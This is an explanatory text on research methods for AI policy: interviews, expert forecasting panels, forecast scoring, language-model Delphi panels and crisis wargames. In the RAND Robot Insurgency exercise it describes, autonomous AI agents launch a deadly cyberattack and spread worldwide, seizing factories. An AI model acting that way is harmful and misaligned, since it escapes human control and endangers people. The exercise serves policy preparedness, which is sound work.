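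Even honest interviewees can misremember events. Someone who knows that a policy failed may wrongly remember having doubted it from the start. A memo or email from the time can settle the matter, and a second witness helps if the two accounts are independent. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) draws on 20 hours of interviews with AI vendors and government agencies about "FactSheets", forms on which vendors describe their products. It also analyses completed forms, which makes it possible to compare what interviewees said about the forms with what vendors wrote on them.

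### What AI researchers said about automating their own work

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 AI researchers they had invited to discuss whether AI will automate AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of the researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

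The interviewees' explanations for this divide are the most useful part of the study. A company researcher said that managers encouraged discussing the subject. One PhD student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some company researchers acknowledged that believers choose to work at these companies, and sceptics said that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for investors. A survey with fixed answers could easily have missed these points. But the team interviewed only seven company researchers and nine academics, and chose many of them for their work on related subjects, so the study cannot show how far the two professions differ in general.

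The counts in the abstract and the results also appear to conflict. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In the results, only 20 addressed the question clearly, of whom ten expected internal use, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Even counting all six mixed answers as internal use gives only 16. The two passages may describe slightly different questions, but Field and colleagues do not explain the difference. They used an AI model, Claude, to sort answers for the charts, and the first author alone developed the themes, so they could not measure agreement between coders.

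### Observation and case studies

Participant observation lets a researcher see what people do instead of relying on interviewees' descriptions. The researcher joins in a group's work and keeps systematic notes. Evans's *Elite Interviewing Module* gives an internship as one opportunity for students to do this. A researcher who sits on an AI standards committee may notice, for example, that two companies draft most of the text, which no member would think to mention. However, people may behave differently when someone is watching, and the observer may come to share the group's outlook. Access is also difficult. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) uses interviews with 22 people who test AI models for weaknesses, partly because the settings where they work restrict observers.

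A case study examines one or a few examples in depth, using whatever methods suit them. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) studied two attempts to connect researchers with government: the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network of more than 500 scholars, practitioners and government leaders. They conclude that influence depends on building relationships and that simpler communication is not enough, although researchers are often urged to "translate" their findings for policymakers. They also recommend existing government channels that academics may not know about.

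Two of the four authors have close ties to the second case. Internet Policy Review's *Charley Johnson* identifies Johnson as the collaborative's former leader. Data & Society's *Public Technology Leadership Collaborative* lists Erie Meyer on its steering committee and quotes Meyer praising the relationships built there. Insiders can learn things about a network that outsiders would struggle to learn, but people who have worked to build relationships are also likely to consider them important. Both cases are bodies that bring researchers and officials together, so they cannot show how often a good brief from a stranger succeeds. Comparing them with policies that researchers influenced without prior contacts would test the conclusion better.

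### What 14 interviews out of 20 can support

Suppose a country requires government agencies to publish a risk assessment before using an AI tool. A researcher interviews 20 officials, all of whom attended the same training course, and 14 say that agencies ignore the rule.

If the 20 interviewees were a random sample, the share of all officials who would say that agencies ignore the rule would probably lie between about 48 and 85 per cent. That range does not allow for bias from recruiting through the course. If 40 of the country's 400 relevant officials attended the course, and 70 per cent of them would say this compared with 20 per cent of the other 360, the overall share would be (28 + 72) / 400, or 25 per cent, but a researcher who interviewed all 40 would still find 70 per cent.

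The researcher can learn more by asking the 14 interviewees how they know. Suppose five saw it happen at their own agencies and nine heard about it from others. The five work at two agencies, and both agencies confirm in writing that they used AI tools without publishing assessments.

| Sentence | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| "Fourteen of the 20 officials we interviewed said that agencies ignore the rule." | Yes, if the text explains how the researcher found them |
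| "At least two agencies used AI tools without the required assessment." | Yes, because the agencies confirmed it |
| "Seventy per cent of officials say that agencies ignore the rule." | No, because the sample came from one course |
| "Most agencies ignore the rule." | No, because the first-hand accounts cover two agencies |
| "Six officials said that agencies follow the rule." | Only if they said so; they may not have known |
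| "Agencies ignore the rule because assessments take too long." | Only as an explanation that interviewees gave |

The sentence about two agencies is enough to justify an audit of the others. It would not justify repealing the rule.

### Anonymity and checking

Many insiders will talk only if nobody can identify them, but readers then cannot check whether they said what the researcher reports or were in a position to know it. *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* (2026) examined 145 articles in 13 leading journals from 2000 to 2023. In 70 per cent of them, researchers used pseudonyms for their interviewees, and about 88 per cent of the articles did not explain the decision on anonymity. Much of the missing information would not have identified anyone:

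| Information | Articles that omitted it |
|---|---|
| Number of interviewees | 26% |
| How the researcher recruited them | 71% |
| A list of interviewees, for example by role | 82% |
| The questions | 90% |

These figures cover what the articles reported, and many of the researchers may have followed good procedures without writing them down. Articles with an appendix on the interviews tended to disclose more.

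Describing interviewees' roles is a partial remedy. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of programmes to prevent discrimination by lending algorithms, classifies its 35 interviewees as lawyers, engineers, regulators or third parties. It publishes the interview guides but keeps details of employers vague. *Evaluation Cards* is more specific, describing one European interviewee as the leader of an evaluation team at a government agency. This shows readers why the person's opinion matters, but few people fit the description. Before publishing such details, a researcher should count how many people they fit, both alone and combined with the person's quotations.

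Numbering the interviewees helps readers see whether one person supplied much of the evidence. In the study by Field and colleagues, for example, at least six quotations come from Participant 6, including two about the divide between companies and academia. Redacted excerpts that include the question also let readers see whether the interviewer prompted the answer. Only two of the 145 political science articles offered transcripts or recordings on request.

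If interviewees consent, an outside reviewer who promises confidentiality can compare a sample of anonymous quotations with the recordings. This confirms what people said, but not whether it was true. If an interviewee refuses, the researcher can treat the conversation as a lead and look for a document that supports the same claim.

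## Surveying experts and collecting forecasts

Interviews can show why insiders expect something to happen, but officials often also need to know how likely it is. Researchers can estimate this likelihood through expert elicitation, a structured way of gathering experts' judgements, often as probabilities. The results depend on who takes part, exactly what the researchers ask, and how they combine and score the answers.

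Three recent projects made these choices differently. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025 for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's methods and first three surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, using a list compiled at MIT. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, and *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) summarises the answers.

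| | LEAP | MIT Delphi study | CFR survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | 272 experts in 37 countries | 350 experts |
| Who counts as an expert | Prominent people whom officials might consult | People with two years in a relevant job, or three substantial research contributions | Foreign policy specialists |
| Main form of answer | Probabilities and ranges | 100 points spread over five levels of harm, and ratings out of five | The outcome each person expects |
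| Period covered | Mostly up to 2030 or 2040 | Up to 2030 | 2035 |

### Choosing and recruiting experts

LEAP's experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Murphy and colleagues found them through citation counts, leading conferences, company and think tank staff lists, and recommendations. These criteria suggest knowledge and influence, but they do not show that someone forecasts well. The panel therefore also includes superforecasters, people whose predictions were very accurate in earlier contests, mostly about geopolitics.

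People who agree to take a survey may differ from those who don't. Of the 4,013 people in Murphy and colleagues' main sampling lists, 280 (7 per cent) completed a survey. About 28 per cent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Staff of leading AI companies were 18 per cent of those invited but 8 per cent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to answers from overrepresented groups, and the results barely changed. This suggests that the large share of respondents with ties to effective altruism did not skew the results much, but weighting cannot correct for differences between an economist who answered and a similar economist who ignored the invitation.

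Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or through other participants, and 163 of them took part. The other participants came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts. Participants rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. Someone who has chosen to study a risk is likely to know more about it, but also to take it more seriously.

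### Wording the questions

Researchers can score a forecast only if they settle beforehand what would count as a correct answer. Murphy and colleagues gave panellists these rules, called resolution criteria, along with background data, which can influence the answers. When asked what share of Americans' working time would involve generative AI by 2030, panellists saw a starting value of 2 per cent, and the median expert predicted 18 per cent. A later version of the source for that value gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 per cent, so the report describes the forecast as roughly a fourfold increase, although the experts thought they were predicting a ninefold one.

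Saeri and colleagues had to compare very different harms on a single scale, so they defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. US agencies typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, which makes a million deaths at least 100 times worse than the financial loss. Two experts who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent may therefore disagree widely about the danger. Saeri and colleagues tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. But the scale covered only harm to people and institutions, so experts still did not know how to rate harm to AI systems themselves, and the main charts leave that risk out.

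The CFR survey has a simpler format, but it records only which outcome each expert expects, without measuring how likely they think it is. About 54 per cent of respondents expect dozens of states and other actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI by 2035, and 46 per cent expect only a few to be able to. If every expert thought the first outcome 54 per cent likely and picked the likelier one, the survey would show 100 per cent expecting it.

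### Asking once or in rounds

In each round of a Delphi study, experts give written reasons with their answers, and they see an anonymous summary of both before revising. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Saeri and colleagues ran their rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

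Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and the written reasons can show that two people disagree only because they read a definition differently. But experts may also move towards the average only because they have seen it. Researchers should therefore publish both the first-round and final-round answers, and check whether the people who changed their minds gave a new reason.

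LEAP's panellists answer separately, without the rounds that show how experts in a Delphi study respond to one another. The institute repeats some questions months later, which shows how opinions respond to events.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the chance of an accident at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 per cent. The mean is 20 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. The mean gives weight to the one very worried expert, who may know something the others don't, while the median hardly reflects how worried that person is. Researchers should choose how to combine the answers before they see the data, and should publish the individual answers.

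Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians. Saeri and colleagues report means for the chance of catastrophe, so a minority with very high estimates could raise the mean considerably. For ratings of who is vulnerable or responsible, they declared a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were equal to it.

### Scoring accuracy

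The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9. If the event happens, they score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it does not happen, they score 0.36 and 0.81, a much larger penalty for the more confident forecaster.

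Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 and reports 0.6 can expect an average score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. If they exaggerate and report 0.9, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and Murphy and colleagues use such rules to reward accurate panellists.

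A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 60 per cent of the events they give a 60 per cent chance occur. Measuring calibration takes many questions. A researcher would need about 180 independent questions to detect reliably that events a forecaster rates at 60 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. Few forecasters have answered that many AI questions with known outcomes.

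### What the panels predicted

The median LEAP expert expected that by 2030 AI would use 7 per cent of American electricity, up from about 1 per cent, and that 15 per cent of adults would use AI for companionship every day, up from 6 per cent. The public generally expected slower progress. Superforecasters' answers were close to the experts' but slightly lower overall. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists, which counts against the common idea that a person's profession determines their view of AI.

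The medians do not show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of experts gave AI more than an 81 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30 per cent. These are seven famous mathematical problems, of which people had solved one. Where panellists could give a range, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

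The MIT Delphi study asked about harm under two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and in the other they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity out of 5, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
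|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They held governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for acting.

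The order of the top five means little, because the severity scores are almost identical. Combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent would also be a mistake, because one event could easily fall under several headings. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn that the estimates summarise what experts believe and are not real-world frequencies. They describe the estimates as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow for a platform estimate of 2 per cent where the experts said 20.

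Saeri and colleagues call for regulation, liability rules and mandatory insurance. The survey supports the view that many experts are seriously worried, but it did not cover which measures would work. It also did not define "pragmatic measures" any further, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

### How LEAP reported a share as a probability

One LEAP question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would say, in December 2030, that each was closest to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. The November 2025 report presented this predicted share of panellists as "a 23% chance" that the world would most resemble the rapid scenario.

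A share of people is not a probability, so a forecast of the share does not show how confident the forecaster is. Suppose Ana is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of a panel will choose "rapid", and thinks that otherwise the share is equally likely to be 10 or 50 per cent. Her expected share is 0.51 × 30 + 0.245 × 10 + 0.245 × 50, or 30 per cent. Ben is 99 per cent sure of 30 per cent and splits the remaining 1 per cent in the same way, so his expected share is 0.99 × 30 + 0.005 × 10 + 0.005 × 50, which is also 30 per cent. They both answer 30, although Ben is nearly certain and Ana is not. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 per cent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

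Neither answer shows how likely Ana or Ben thinks rapid progress is. titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why a panellist's own probability can differ from the share of the panel she predicts will choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. She should then predict a share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent. The two numbers are sure to match only if she expects the whole panel to choose the right answer.

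Another forum reader, Yarrow Bouchard, first spotted the mistake, and titotal then raised it with the institute, which corrected the report that month. In the corrected version, the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. At least one copy of the original is still online, so anyone who cites the figure should check which version they have.

The corrected sentence still rests on flawed data. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel said that he had misread it and given his own probability of rapid progress. Other panellists probably did the same, and nobody can now separate their answers from the rest. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less than that had no suitable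 option.

The institute had a good reason for its unusual wording, which allows the forecasts to be scored. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error does not invalidate the rest. But this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general, and readers were likely to quote it. titotal suggests asking panellists directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that can be scored.

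In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute worded a similar question better. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave 80 per cent and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40 per cent, half of that 80 per cent. The post's heading leaves out the condition and gives the median forecast as AGI "by 2050".

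### How the forecasts turned out

On tests of what AI can do, LEAP's experts were far too cautious:

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
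| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath result comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd was on the panel and scored his own forecasts along with other people's. His figure for the end of 2025, 40 per cent, matches the 40.7 per cent in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, so the two probably refer to the same set of problems. Murphy and colleagues defined saturation as 90 per cent on the benchmark's first three tiers, and 23 per cent of the experts expected AI to reach it by 2030. This figure is a share of experts, unlike the unrelated 23 per cent in the question about rapid progress.

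The programming result is less dramatic than it looks, because one good run can move the score a long way on such a short test. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out that the test had only 15 problems at the time. The best models had each solved one, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved five. The forecast was still wrong, because the question was about the score. Todd gives an even higher figure of 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

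Panellists answered the Millennium Prize question in August and September 2025. The wording in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), "solve or substantially assist in solving", covers what AI did a year later. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication and then a two-year wait before it awards the prize, so the date of a solution is not the date of an award. The 20 per cent estimate for 2030 appears in Bazir's news summary, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Its Brier score is 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. One result cannot show poor calibration, since events with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five, but the other two forecasts missed in the same direction.

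Todd found the same pattern in other forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054. Todd himself put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

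This evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests. Faster progress in AI raises mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together, so several wrong forecasts may reflect one mistake. Todd covers 18 months in which progress was unusually fast, and in a slower period the same forecasters might have looked too bold. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In the one-year forecasts that Epoch AI examined, the median for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, almost exactly right, though the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

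The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the forecasts on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Officials therefore have little reason to prefer either group on its general record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the tournament's organisers also wanted to know whether people who are accurate in the short term make better long-term forecasts. No one can test this directly for forecasts of human extinction in time for the result to be useful.

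### Using forecasts that may be too low

The large errors concern what AI systems can do, so they don't justify raising every forecast about AI. People may adopt these systems much more slowly than the systems improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panellist compares capabilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because self-driving cars, for instance, need approval city by city. The record is also of little use for judging estimates of harm. The experts in the MIT Delphi study could have underestimated how capable AI will be and still overestimated the chance of a catastrophe.

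A researcher who uses a forecast of AI capabilities can allow for these errors by planning for the experts' upper estimates as well as the median. They can also tie a rule to an event instead of a date, so that a duty begins when a model passes a certain test, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035. Sometimes the error doesn't affect the decision. If a rule is justified whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 per cent, an estimate of 10 per cent leads to the right decision even if the true figure is 3 or 40 per cent.

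Collecting forecasts is still worth doing, because officials who ignore formal forecasts have to rely on informal ones. The claim that AI "will improve considerably" is too vague to be proved wrong, but LEAP's experts gave numbers and dates, so anyone can now see how far off they were and in which direction. Experts can also learn from their errors. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts on the panel raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

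Forecasts can also show what people disagree about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Someone who wants to settle that dispute should therefore study how firms use AI before collecting more predictions about its capabilities.

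### Language models as stand-in experts

Because a Delphi study is slow and expensive, Lorenz and Fritz tried running one with language models. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or security compliance officer. Each copy made an estimate and explained it, another copy summarised the answers anonymously, and the five then revised their estimates.

The quantities in such studies, such as the chance that a certain attack succeeds, usually have no known answer. Lorenz and Fritz therefore began with results they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking test, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. Panels based on two leading models were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels lost most of their accuracy when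 Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tests, which shows that the models used what they knew about the agents. However, filling a gap in a table of known scores is much easier than estimating a new kind of harm.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by only 5. In another, the models' estimates of ransom payments were far too low. Their reasoning showed that most of the copies had multiplied two figures given in the instructions, the share of victims who pay (30 per cent) and the average payment ($550,000). Rewording the question removed most of the gap. A trial run like this might have exposed the confusion in LEAP's question before 339 experts saw it.

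The models were least reliable at estimating their own uncertainty. Their stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Giving copies of one model different roles produced little disagreement. Their estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after discussion, while estimates from different models still differed by 4.4. Five copies of one model therefore provide closer to one expert's judgement than five, so a researcher should use several models and report their first answers. Agreement with human experts is limited evidence of accuracy, since models learn from what experts write and may share their mistakes.

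AI systems have a better record on ordinary forecasting questions, whose answers eventually become known. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, avoids this problem by reporting on a live contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier.

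Policy forecasts are usually harder to test, because they predict what will happen if a government does something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the tasks that AI systems haven't yet shown they can do. Suppose a model predicts 100 serious incidents next year if a reporting rule passes and 150 if it doesn't. If the rule passes and 100 incidents follow, the first forecast was right, but nobody can observe how many there would have been without the rule. Human experts' forecasts have the same problem. To find out whether the rule worked, researchers would need a comparison, such as similar places that adopted it at different times.

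## Running wargames and tabletop exercises

Researchers can ask people to play the decision-makers in an AI crisis to get some idea of what officials would argue about and which facts they would be missing. Even a perfect forecast of the crisis would not show these things.

### Tabletop exercises, wargames and experimental games

In a tabletop exercise, players discuss a scripted crisis, and the script continues unchanged whatever they decide. In a wargame, rules or an umpire determine how players' choices change what happens next. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of American military wargaming by Congress's audit office, similarly defines a wargame as a representation of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences. An experimental game can take either form, but researchers run it many times, vary one feature, and randomly assign players to the versions.

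People use the terms "wargame" and "tabletop exercise" loosely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls the game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, although players' choices drive the whole story. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) calls its game a wargame, although players' choices in the first half did not affect the second. Readers should therefore check whether players' choices affected later events and whether the researchers compared different versions of the game.

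| | Tabletop exercise | Wargame | Experimental game |
|---|---|---|---|
| After players decide | The script continues | Rules or an umpire determine the consequences | Either |
| Between runs | The players change | The players and the story change | One feature changes by design |
| A question it suits | What would officials want to know? | How might rivals react to each other? | Does a hotline make escalation less likely? |
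| Example | RAND's Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | The game by Lamparth and colleagues |

### Designing a game

A research team has eight things to settle, most of them before anyone plays:

1. Write down the research question. "What would ministers need to know before shutting down a widely used AI model?" suits a single discussion, but "Would they shut it down?" needs many runs.
2. Write a scenario that leaves the answer open, and show it to someone who expects a different answer.
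3. Recruit players who hold or have held the jobs in the game, and record who declined.
4. Choose the number of turns. A second turn shows whether players change course when the facts change, but it leaves less time for each discussion.
5. Decide who works out the consequences of players' choices, and have that person write down each ruling with a reason.
6. Give notetakers the same form for every run, with space for objections as well as decisions.
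7. Have two people code the notes separately, and count groups as well as remarks.
8. Publish the scenario, the rules, the players' backgrounds and any changes between runs along with the findings.

Teams easily neglect the last three steps because the event takes so much organising. UK government guidance says that the main purpose of an analytical wargame should be to collect data for later analysis. NATO's wargaming handbook has a separate chapter on analysis and reporting.

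### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs an exercise series called "Day After AGI" on crises that advanced AI might cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, over two months from spring 2025. A run takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent their assigned office's interests but need not imitate anyone who has held it.

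In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have found that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown. The players again recommend a response and look back at their first decisions.

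Dedicated notetakers record the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans they wished already existed. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all the runs.

The main finding was that players' preferred response depended on whom they held responsible for the attack. Players who blamed China saw it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. Players who suspected terrorists wanted a broad coalition that included China, and those who suspected a rogue AI wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do all of these at once, so players in every run wanted faster ways to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

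Players in all four runs wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, but doubted that the government could do it. They also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a private channel to China about rogue AI. In two runs they discussed what to ask of the public, and disagreed. Some wanted people to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

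Few of the players had worked in government:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former officials | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and only the fourth group consisted of officials, so the preferences attributed to "participants" are mostly those of analysts. Reporting the fourth run separately would show whether the officials raised different points. Smith and colleagues also imply in the text that every group included someone who had served as a principal, but their table lists none in the third.

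### Three exercises with European officials

RAND Europe's exercises involved participants closer to the people who would face a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per exercise played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

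In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers can pressure its developer, but doing so means admitting that they backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable open model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and they didn't know which critical systems were most exposed. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, regular reviews of cyber defences, and government staff who could test models independently. They also found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

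These are good leads because government officials can check them outside the game by asking their offices whether a threshold exists and who has the authority to declare a crisis.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising gives players much more freedom. Four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, compete to develop AI that would radically transform society. In each turn, a team invests in research and chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, without knowing what the others are doing. Teams can also keep their actions secret. The facilitator then works out the results, using scores for money and for military, cyber and diplomatic power, and sometimes dice.

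Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert helped the three lead facilitators list their lessons separately and then sort them together. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in most games, and companies usually sided with their own country's government. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. After the games, the facilitators were more worried that a country losing the AI race would attack the country in the lead.

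They are frank about the weaknesses of this evidence:

- The same three people helped design the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper.
- They regularly exchanged experiences, so their three accounts are not independent.
- They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and otherwise relied largely on memory.
- Players tended to be young, educated, affluent and from Europe or North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to.
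- The game treats start-ups as outside shocks, although small companies have led much of the real innovation.

The finding about safety delays shows that people who know about AI risks can still take them when a game rewards speed. But the teams are racing to meet victory conditions, and a player who deploys unsafe AI harms no real people. Company directors might be more or less cautious with real money and lives at stake.

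The facilitators observed that players acting as China took AI safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. Since most players were Western, this is evidence of how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that people who role-play confidently do so accurately, and found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

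### What four runs can establish

Suppose all four groups in an exercise choose the same option. If such groups choose it with probability p, the chance that four in a row will do so is p⁴. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p⁴ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

If four groups all make the same choice, slightly more than half of all such groups could still choose something else. If one of the four differs, the lower bound on the share of groups that would make the majority's choice falls to about 25 per cent.

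| Runs, all with the same choice | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 14 | 81% |
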